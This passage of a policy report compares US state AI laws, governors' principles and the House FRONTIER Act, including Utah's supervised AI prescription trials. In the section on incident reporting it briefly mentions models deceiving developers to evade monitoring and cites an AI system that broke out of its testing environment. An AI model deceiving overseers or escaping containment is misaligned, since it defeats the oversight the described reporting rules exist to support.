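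Ignorance was also only part of the trouble. Much of the argument was about who should pay for precautions and who should be liable for discrimination, and people who understood AI perfectly could still disagree about that. Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the requirements to assess a system's impact and manage its risks, which EPIC regards as important protections. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, voted for it but said that it did "nowhere near enough". The duties that survived are mostly those that need the least technical knowledge. For example, a company can tell an applicant that it used software without being able to measure whether the software discriminates. The new law is closer to what Colorado's officials could competently supervise, but it lacks much of the protection that the original promised.

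### Moore's order and Utah's trials

Moore said in October that parts of his 2024 AI order were "antiquated now", which supports the critics' claim that state rules on AI go out of date quickly, in this case within about two and a half years. But the order mainly directed how Maryland's own agencies should adopt and use AI, and a governor can replace such an order by signing a new one. Sloan reports that Moore defended the change by saying that operations might shift but his values would not. Values don't help much in choosing a technical threshold, but they may be enough to decide that a person should review a decision to refuse someone benefits.

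Utah, whose governor, Spencer Cox, is another of the Council's leaders, has a more systematic way to address gaps in its understanding of AI. In 2024 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within its Department of Commerce. The office can relax particular state rules for companies that agree to run supervised trials and report the results. In January 2026 it let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

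Doctronic's system can renew human clinicians' existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check its output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello considers these meaningful safeguards. When a reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) asked early on for a refill of a normally eligible drug, the system refused and transferred the request to a doctor.

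In October the office went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. This is harder than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has made the original diagnosis. The state limited the system to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the office also approved trials in prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy at about the same time.

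These trials are the best counterexample to the competence argument, because Utah began them without knowing how well the systems would perform and designed them to find out. They also count against the comparative argument in one area, professional licensing. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs the office, said that his department constantly redraws the legal lines between professions, which he called "our core expertise". States license doctors and pharmacists, so Utah's officials probably know more than most members of Congress about which medical tasks can safely be reassigned.

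How much a state can learn from such trials depends on their size. If n independent cases produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If there were no serious errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. A 0.6 per cent error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, since a doctor can usually stop a bad treatment before it does lasting harm, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill a patient at the wrong dose.

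The trials also show more about uses of AI than about its development. Cox drew that line before he joined the Council. According to Cabrera in *‘States must act’*, he told technology executives that government should not dictate how they develop AI but had to step in when a product threatened children. The principles he now supports go further, because they call for independent safety reviews of advanced models. Utah can stop an acne trial after the hundredth patient, but it could not recall a dangerous model whose weights were already public. Models that pose that kind of risk have to be evaluated before release, and Utah's experience in licensing doctors would be of little help in evaluating them.

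## What supporters of federal preemption say

### The response to the principles

Supporters of federal preemption had said very little about the governors' principles by early December 2026. Neither the White House nor Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate's attempt at a moratorium in 2025, appears to have responded publicly. The US Chamber of Commerce, the internet trade association NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, regularly argue for a national standard, but none of them seems to have responded either.

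Obernolte came closest to criticizing the governors' bid that day. According to Charles, major parts of Obernolte's package had already moved through the relevant House committees and were waiting for action by the full House. But Obernolte was predicting when his own bill would pass, and his quoted words don't refer to the governors.

Supporters of preemption may have stayed silent because the NGA's statement came out on the Sunday before Thanksgiving and contained only general positions, which gave them no amendment or vote to fight. They also had a more urgent problem, because three days earlier Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the House bill, had outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's campaign as entering the new Congress after "a run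 of setbacks".

The trade group in that title is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. On 1 December it published a report on the year's state AI bills, and its president, Matt Schruers, defended a national standard at a conference in Washington. The report and his remarks dealt with state laws in general and repeated a case that CCIA has made since at least 2025. CCIA would probably make the same case to the governors, but neither the report nor the remarks were a response to the principles.

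CCIA is part of a broad coalition. The signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) include NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association, Adam Thierer of R Street and conservative groups that campaign for veterans and against government waste. Trade associations mostly want one set of rules that their members can afford to follow, and a strict national law might satisfy them. Many free-market groups would dislike such a law because they want less regulation from any level of government.

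### The cost of a patchwork

The most common argument for preemption is that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of AI rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports two of Schruers's examples from the conference. Some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. States could also define AI products differently, leaving a company unsure whether a law covers its software. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that the country has already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

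Supporters often point to the number of state AI bills. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law. TechNet, a network of technology executives, put the year's total at more than 1,000 and called the result a "maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had introduced such bills.

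These figures exaggerate the burden, because only about 12 per cent of the 2025 bills passed. A count of laws also does not measure how often they conflict. CCIA's categories for 2026 include chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas of real people, and one state's restrictions on fake videos of actors do not make another state's chatbot law harder to comply with. But a single conflict, over age checks for example, could cost a company more than dozens of compatible laws.

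Wagener also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The figure is therefore a forecast about economic growth and doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much growth the forecast needs. Federal taxes bring in about 17 per cent of the country's output. If the extra output yielded tax at that rate, it would have to come to

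$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion,

or roughly 1 per cent of everything the United States is likely to produce over the decade. State AI laws would have to slow adoption across the whole economy to cause a loss that large. This is conceivable if AI becomes as valuable as its developers expect, but the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A full account would also have to subtract the value of any harm that the state laws prevent.

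The best reply to the patchwork argument is that states have been copying one another, at least on frontier models. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act calls for similar disclosures and incident reports. Illinois has similar safeguards and adds the annual audits, which begin in 2028. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called this approach "reverse federalism", because matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts.

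This is good evidence that the leading developers can accept state rules on frontier models, but weaker evidence that other developers can. Two of the richest AI companies negotiated over these laws, and a smaller competitor might have asked for different terms. Illinois's audits also show that states that start with similar rules can end up with different ones.

Schruers's age-verification example concerns rules on how AI is used, where states have converged less. The House draft would mainly displace rules on how AI is developed and leave states free to regulate its use, so it would not remove much of the patchwork he describes. A company that makes hiring software would still have to follow different discrimination rules in different states, even if Congress settled every question about testing frontier models.

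Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, offered another solution on the same panel. He argued that a strong enough federal law would give companies a common standard, and that ordinary conflict preemption could resolve direct contradictions between that law and state law. This approach would not help a company facing two state laws that conflict with each other but are each compatible with the federal statute.

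Governors already limit the patchwork of state AI laws somewhat by vetoing bills. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or otherwise blocked earlier, wide-ranging bills that they considered too onerous for the industry, and that legislators have since proposed narrower ones. Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 before signing the milder 2025 law. Glenn Youngkin, then Virginia's Republican governor, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems in 2025.

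But industry groups cannot rely on such vetoes. In May 2026 CCIA asked Ned Lamont, Connecticut's Democratic governor, to veto a broad AI bill that it said risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### California's influence on other states

Supporters also argue that a single large state can end up making rules for the whole country. In September 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Adam Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress needed to set a clear national framework promptly (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

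California has this influence partly because developers train one frontier model and sell access to it everywhere. If California requires a safety test before release, the developer will run the test once, and customers in Texas will get a model shaped by California's rules, even though they cannot vote out the legislators who made them. The developer could withdraw from California instead, but the state has about 39 million people, and many of the leading developers are based there.

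Courts are unlikely to stop California's AI laws from influencing companies in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all of the affected farms were in other states, but the Supreme Court let the law stand. The decision makes it harder to argue that a state's AI law is unconstitutional merely because it changes how companies elsewhere make their products. Anyone who objects to California's influence therefore has a good reason to ask Congress for a statute.

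This argument and the complaint about a patchwork can both be true, but of different laws. Where companies follow California's rule everywhere, they have one rulebook, not a patchwork. The strictest rule on developing models tends to spread this way, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. Rules on how AI is used can continue to differ, because a company can much more easily show a chatbot warning only to users in Utah.

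Defending the content of California's current law does not address who should have made it, and a future California legislature could require something much more expensive. Defenders of state regulation can argue that the California rules that affect other states so far are mild. When a company publishes its safety plan to comply with California law, a Texan can read it too, at no cost to Texas. They can also argue that legislators outside the Democratic states have wanted such rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has proposed a law under which AI companies would publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

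The governors' principles partly answer the objection by making the federal government responsible for the national risks of AI development. But the NGA's Principles of Federalism would let California keep a stricter rule, which would still affect people in other states. The governors' offer would therefore do little to satisfy a supporter of preemption who cares mainly about California's influence.

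### The burden on small companies

Schruers also argued that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw their services from states where compliance is too difficult. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, Thierer (2026) predicts a similar burden for "smaller application providers", companies that build products on other developers' models.

The reasoning is sound because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a company has to spend $10,000 on lawyers and software changes for each state's law, and thirty states have one. The $300,000 total would be 15 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million, but 0.0001 per cent for a company that earns $300 billion. The real costs vary widely from law to law, but any cost that does not grow with sales will take up a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue.

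Thierer also worries about open-source AI. A volunteer group that publishes a model for anyone to download has no sales revenue to pay a lawyer. It also has no practical way to keep the model out of a particular state, so unlike a subscription service, it could not respond to a bad law by withdrawing from that state.

States can protect small companies by exempting them. California's law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties on catastrophic risk, and start-ups are unlikely to train a model above its computing threshold anyway. Colorado's 2024 law excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties for organisations that used AI systems. Exemptions are harder to justify for some rules on how AI is used, because a small company's chatbot can also encourage a child to harm himself.

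Preemption would not necessarily help small companies. They would have one set of rules to follow instead of many, but complying with it could still be too expensive for a start-up, which could no longer choose to operate only in states with lighter rules. Small companies would gain most from a uniform national law with light requirements. CCIA's largest members would benefit from such a law too, and they can afford more lobbyists than the start-ups whose difficulties Schruers describes.

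The governors agree that rules should not shut small companies out, and they would address this by making state laws more consistent. This is probably the weakest part of their answer to the industry, because a start-up would have to wait for dozens of legislatures to cooperate.

### Competition with China

Supporters also argue that state regulation could help China overtake the United States in AI. Sloan reports that Trump has stressed the need to stay competitive with Chinese technology. Thierer told the House subcommittee that mistakes in AI policy could have profound consequences for national security and geopolitical competitiveness. NetChoice agrees with the administration that the growing patchwork of state laws is among the greatest risks to American dominance in AI.

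When his Axios interview turned to whether regulating AI would let China win, Moore replied, according to Curi, that the contest was not between the two countries but one of "man versus machine". That may be effective politics, since Moore also said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control, but it does not answer the argument about China. People can lose control of a technology while two countries compete over it, and a governor who wants humans to stay in control should care which country's developers set the pace.

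The Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium gave a better reply. They accepted that AI was "the next front in industrial competition" with China and pointed out that states had already acted against Chinese influence, for example by banning companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland. But they argued that the country should not sacrifice its people's health and safety to compete. Their argument implies that state protections are worth keeping even if they make the country less competitive. The NGA's 2026 principles go further and present these protections as a competitive advantage, on the theory that public distrust will hold AI back.

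Whether state laws help China depends on how much they slow American developers. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan is unlikely to delay a frontier model by long, since the large companies already write such plans. Access to advanced chips and electricity probably matters far more. A state could do serious damage by requiring a licence for every new model and taking a year to issue it, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require no such licence.

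China's national rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities since 2023, and have required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Those rules weaken the claim that regulation itself makes a country fall behind in AI. They weaken the argument for uniform rules less, because Chinese developers mainly deal with one national regulator, and a supporter of preemption could reasonably want the same simplicity for American companies.

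### The executive order of December 2025

Trump adopted the patchwork argument as policy. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, recounts that in November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (WLF, 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, with Cruz beside him.

An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so Trump used powers he already had. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told White House officials to draft recommendations for a preemptive statute. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" funds, the part of a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme meant for purposes other than building networks. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly,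 so a state that lost this money could argue in court that Congress had never attached such a condition to it.

The Justice Department has since supported xAI in two cases against states. One was the suit that stopped Colorado from enforcing its 2024 law. The other concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department filed in support.

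Minnesota has won so far. The court refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to ask for one. On 4 September it also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on the same delay and on the lack of irreparable harm to the company. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day.

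Lawsuits like this are a slow way to create a national standard. xAI's claim against Minnesota rests on the First Amendment, so a victory would remove one state's law for reasons that might not apply to a law on safety plans or hiring. The case is also awkward for supporters of preemption, who usually talk about protecting innovation from paperwork. Many people who would spare a start-up from filling out thirty sets of forms would still want their state to ban software that makes fake nude images of real people.

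Six months after Trump signed the order, Levy found that states were increasingly regulating AI, including how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI systems. Pressure from Washington may still have worked in particular cases. The White House called Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable", and he withdrew it earlier this year, but he plans to reintroduce it next session. The broadband condition may also have made some legislators more cautious, which a count of new laws would not show.

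### The March 2026 framework and the search for a deal

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations the order had called for. According to the National Governors Association's summary, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It also said that states should not regulate AI development, because that involves interstate commerce and national security, and should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

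The framework leaves states more power than its critics sometimes suggest. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prohibit fraud, their control over where companies build data centres, and their rules for government agencies' use of AI. The governors ask for similar freedom to regulate how AI is used. The word "general" matters, though, because a state could apply its ordinary fraud law to a fraudster who used a chatbot, but a law written specifically for chatbots would be more vulnerable to preemption, especially if a court decided that it unduly burdened a lawful use.

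The White House and the governors disagree most about what should replace state rules on AI development. The governors want independent reviews and incident reports. The White House recommends relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards, without a new federal body to make AI rules. Under the White House framework, Congress would take away the states' authority over development and put few new duties on developers, so the framework is closer to a moratorium than the phrase "national standard" implies.

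Schruers welcomed the framework on the day it appeared and said it underlined the urgency of American leadership. No law had followed by early December, but the White House and members of Congress spent much of the year discussing what supporters of preemption might offer in exchange for one.

In June the administration offered to support new federal online safety laws in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the package included the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital replicas of real people. Some of preemption's firmest supporters objected. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow called it a bad deal that technology companies should reject, because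 they believed the online safety laws violated the Constitution.

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company might prefer fifty state disclosure laws to a federal power to block its models. Schruers had said in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

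The November midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress, further weakened the supporters' position. Supporters disagree about what will happen next. Thierer expects the new majority to prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and state laws to multiply as a result. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, is more hopeful. He reasons that the president, who favours light regulation, could veto any bill, so Democrats who want a law will have to moderate it. Both could be right about the incentives, since a majority that cannot get its preferred law past the president may decide to spend its time on hearings instead.

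### Republican opposition to preemption

The dispute has divided Republicans since at least the spring of 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget, so they tied the moratorium to federal money. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this on condition that it affected only a $500 million fund for AI deployment, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025).

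On 27 June, the day of that ruling, seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House asking them to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill but objected that Congress would suspend state protections for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Washington. They named laws they thought every state should support, including Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to an AI system.

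Cox signed the letter, as did Jeff Landry of Louisiana and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, who now sit with him on the NGA's executive committee. Braun did not, although he now helps lead the governors' campaign. Well over half of the 27 Republican governors at the time signed, and not signing did not necessarily mean supporting the moratorium. Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign either, yet Curi lists him among the governors who present themselves as filling the gap left by Washington.

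Forty state attorneys general also opposed the 10-year AI moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes their warning that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from Republican and Democratic legislatures. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, made the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists. When she abandoned it, the moratorium had no chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, but he was still working for preemption in December. The vote shows that the Senate would not accept that moratorium in that bill, but it is much weaker evidence of what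 senators would accept in exchange for real federal rules.

Preemption failed again later in 2025, when Congress dropped similar language from the annual defence bill. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* attributes this to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. Republicans in Washington have therefore repeatedly faced objections from Republicans in the states, which are harder to dismiss as hostility to business or to Trump.

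### Objections from advocates of stricter rules

People who want stronger regulation could object that the governors concede too much. The governors make it easier for Congress to argue that California, New York and Illinois should never have regulated frontier models by leaving responsibility for the national risks of AI development to Washington. They also concede this before Congress has passed any federal rule to replace those states' laws.

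At the December conference, Butler agreed that Congress should lead, but wanted federal law to match the strongest protections that states had established. Congress could pass a weak federal law and still respect stricter state laws, as the governors ask. Under Butler's approach, a resident of a state with no AI law would get protections as strong as California's.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. That would go much further than the governors' independent reviews, so companies that fear a charter requirement might see the governors as allies.

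The groups that signed the Check My Ads letter opposed any bargain over preemption. They supported parts of the House draft, including funding for workforce training and transparency requirements for the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass these without giving the industry a ban on state regulation. The governors' principles leave more room for a bargain because they set conditions for preemption and don't rule it out.

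Fiefia's views show how hard it is to keep to the governors' proposed division of responsibility. He told the conference that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Yet his Utah bill, much like California's law, would require AI companies to follow safety protocols and report incidents. Asked about a three-year federal preemption of such laws, he called three years "a lifetime in AI". If his bill passes in the coming session, Cox will have to decide whether to sign a rule on AI development, an area that his own principles leave mainly to Washington.

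## How the governors' principles compare with the House bill

Under both the governors' principles and the House proposal, developers of frontier models should face outside reviews and report serious incidents. The two differ on whether a state may set a stricter rule. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first version of the House proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced revised rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would displace a wide range of state laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act would displace a narrower range with no end date.

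### The June draft

The June draft's safety rules cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's. A company with such a model falls under the rules only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Most companies that only use AI would have no duties under these provisions.

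A large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. It would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. The company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

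Large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Center. Starting within a year of enactment, it would check whether the company was following its own plan and whether the plan was good enough, and it would report every six months. To run this system, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029. The Center's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

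Section 121 of the draft would preempt state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could not pass such laws or enforce existing ones. They would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights laws, along with product liability claims and rules on how people deploy and use AI.

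The three-year limit applies only to the preemption, so the federal duties would continue after the preemption ended. State laws would probably become enforceable again without a new vote. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy law had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which took effect again when Congress repealed the federal one. Under the draft, states therefore could not go beyond the federal requirements for three years, but could afterwards unless Congress extended the preemption. Trahan's office says the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged with the issue. The deadline would also give developers three years to lobby for an extension.

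### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) keeps the larger draft's rules on frontier models but omits most of the rest, including the sections on workers and research. So the frontier bill formally before the House in November 2026 no longer had the three-year limit that people still associated with the proposal. Trahan's outline of 19 November, which would let stronger state laws survive, would change the terms again only if the sponsors amended the bill or introduced a new one.

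The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register, and hire an auditor every year |
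| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organisation |

Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model, earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development. California's main duties would not apply, because its annual revenue is below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would count it as a large developer and require a safety plan and a yearly audit. But the auditor would check only whether the company followed its plan, and nobody with a federal licence would have to judge whether the plan was adequate.

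A new under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would exempt harmless models if the law began to cover them as training costs rose. But it is at least as likely that developers will learn to build dangerous models with less computation, given how much DeepSeek achieved below California's threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to those models.

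The biggest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Obernolte's office lists no such power in its summary of the June draft.

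Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act replaces the June draft's general ban on state rules on AI development with a ban on only those rules that cover disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks and incident reports. For example, Trahan's office says the June draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt it, because AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk.

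### Development, reviews and incident reports

The governors would leave the national risks of AI development to the federal government, which is roughly the area the FRONTIER Act takes over. Their position on the June draft's broader ban is less clear, because a state could defend a rule on bias in training data as protection for its residents.

The principles and both House texts mostly agree on regulating the use of AI. States could still regulate how employers, doctors and landlords use it. The FRONTIER Act also expressly protects state laws on state agencies' use of AI and on harm to children from AI systems, which is Cox's main concern.

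The principles do not specify who would choose and pay the independent reviewers, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer would. The developer and its annual auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. A developer could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency, as bond issuers could with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Organisations licensed to verify models would face more control, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the developer had ignored its advice.

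A bad review would not by itself stop a release. A licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to issue an order. For less urgent problems, the organisation would recommend corrections and give an opinion on the developer's response. The governors could support this arrangement or demand a stricter one without contradicting their principles.

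The bill treats precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model with enormous expected medical benefits could therefore pass with a risk that few people would accept from a less useful one. The governors ask for safeguards that match credible, evidence-based risks, which is compatible with this test but doesn't require it.

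The FRONTIER Act shortens the June draft's deadline for incident reports from 15 days, the same as California's, to 72 hours, the same as New York's and Illinois's. Developers would have to report stolen model weights, loss of control of a model and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cites an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. That would probably count as a loss of control, so the company would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The governors ask for reports of "serious" incidents, which could cover the same events or far fewer.

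In September, Cox called on Congress to create "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI", with mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The FRONTIER Act includes the reports and evaluations but, unlike the June draft, has no whistleblower protection. Cox's word "consistent" suggests he may accept more uniformity in development rules than the NGA's general policy on preemption allows.

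The principles also include help for workers. Under the June draft, a company whose mass layoff was due substantially to AI would have to say so in its advance notice and estimate AI's share of the job losses. The draft would also fund better employment forecasts. But on direct help for displaced workers, it orders only a study of a possible assistance programme. It does even less to meet Moore's request that workers have a voice in how employers deploy AI.

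### Why the bill fails the governors' test

Both House texts satisfy some of the NGA's conditions for preemption. Each would explicitly displace state law, and catastrophic risks from frontier models are national in scope. States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties, though under the FRONTIER Act a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

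Neither text would let a state keep enforcing a stricter standard. The June draft would bar enforcement for three years and the FRONTIER Act indefinitely. If California decided that the 72-hour deadline for incident reports was too long and required them within a day, federal law would block the change, even though a company could easily meet both deadlines.

Trahan's office calls the June draft "cooperative federalism" and compares it to the Clean Air Act. That comparison supports the governors as much as the sponsors, because the act generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution. For new cars, only California may write its own standards, with federal permission, and other states may copy them. Congress could treat AI as the act treats cars, with one federal standard and one approved stricter alternative. That would reduce the patchwork of state rules without removing every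 state's power to go further, though developers would still complain that California was making rules for the whole country.

State rules could also stop applying before the federal rules replacing them took effect. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their safety plans but does not delay its preemption of state law. The first licensed assessments could take longer, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after it licensed the first organisation with capacity for the work. California already requires developers to publish a plan. If the federal law displaced that requirement at once, a developer could go up to a year without a legal duty to keep its plan public. The sponsors could prevent this by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

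Governors would get little formal influence over the new system. The state role would go to attorneys general, whom voters in 43 states elect separately from the governor. A Democratic governor with a Republican attorney general might have no right to see the incident reports that her state received. The Commerce Department would take public comments on its rules, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it to consult governors in particular. The governors have mainly asked Congress to include them while it writes the law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte invited comments from stakeholders, experts and the public in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), so governors had at least the same chance to comment as anyone else.

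### Four state laws under the House proposal

Which state laws would be preempted depends heavily on the exact wording of the preemption clause. California's 2025 law SB 53 covers frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Utah requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with an AI system if the customer clearly asks. Colorado's Senate Bill 189 governs the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring.

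| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably displaced | Mostly displaced; whistleblower protection kept | Section 121's ban on development rules; section 9(a), on the three banned subjects |
| RAISE Act | Probably displaced | Mostly displaced; ownership filings unclear | The same clauses, and section 9(a)(2) on registration |
| Utah's chatbot rule | Kept | Kept | Section 121's exception for use; outside section 9(a), with further protection in 9(c)(2) |
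| Colorado's SB 189 | Kept for organisations that use AI; unclear for any duties on developers | Kept | Section 121's exception for use; outside section 9(a), with further protection in 9(c)(2) |

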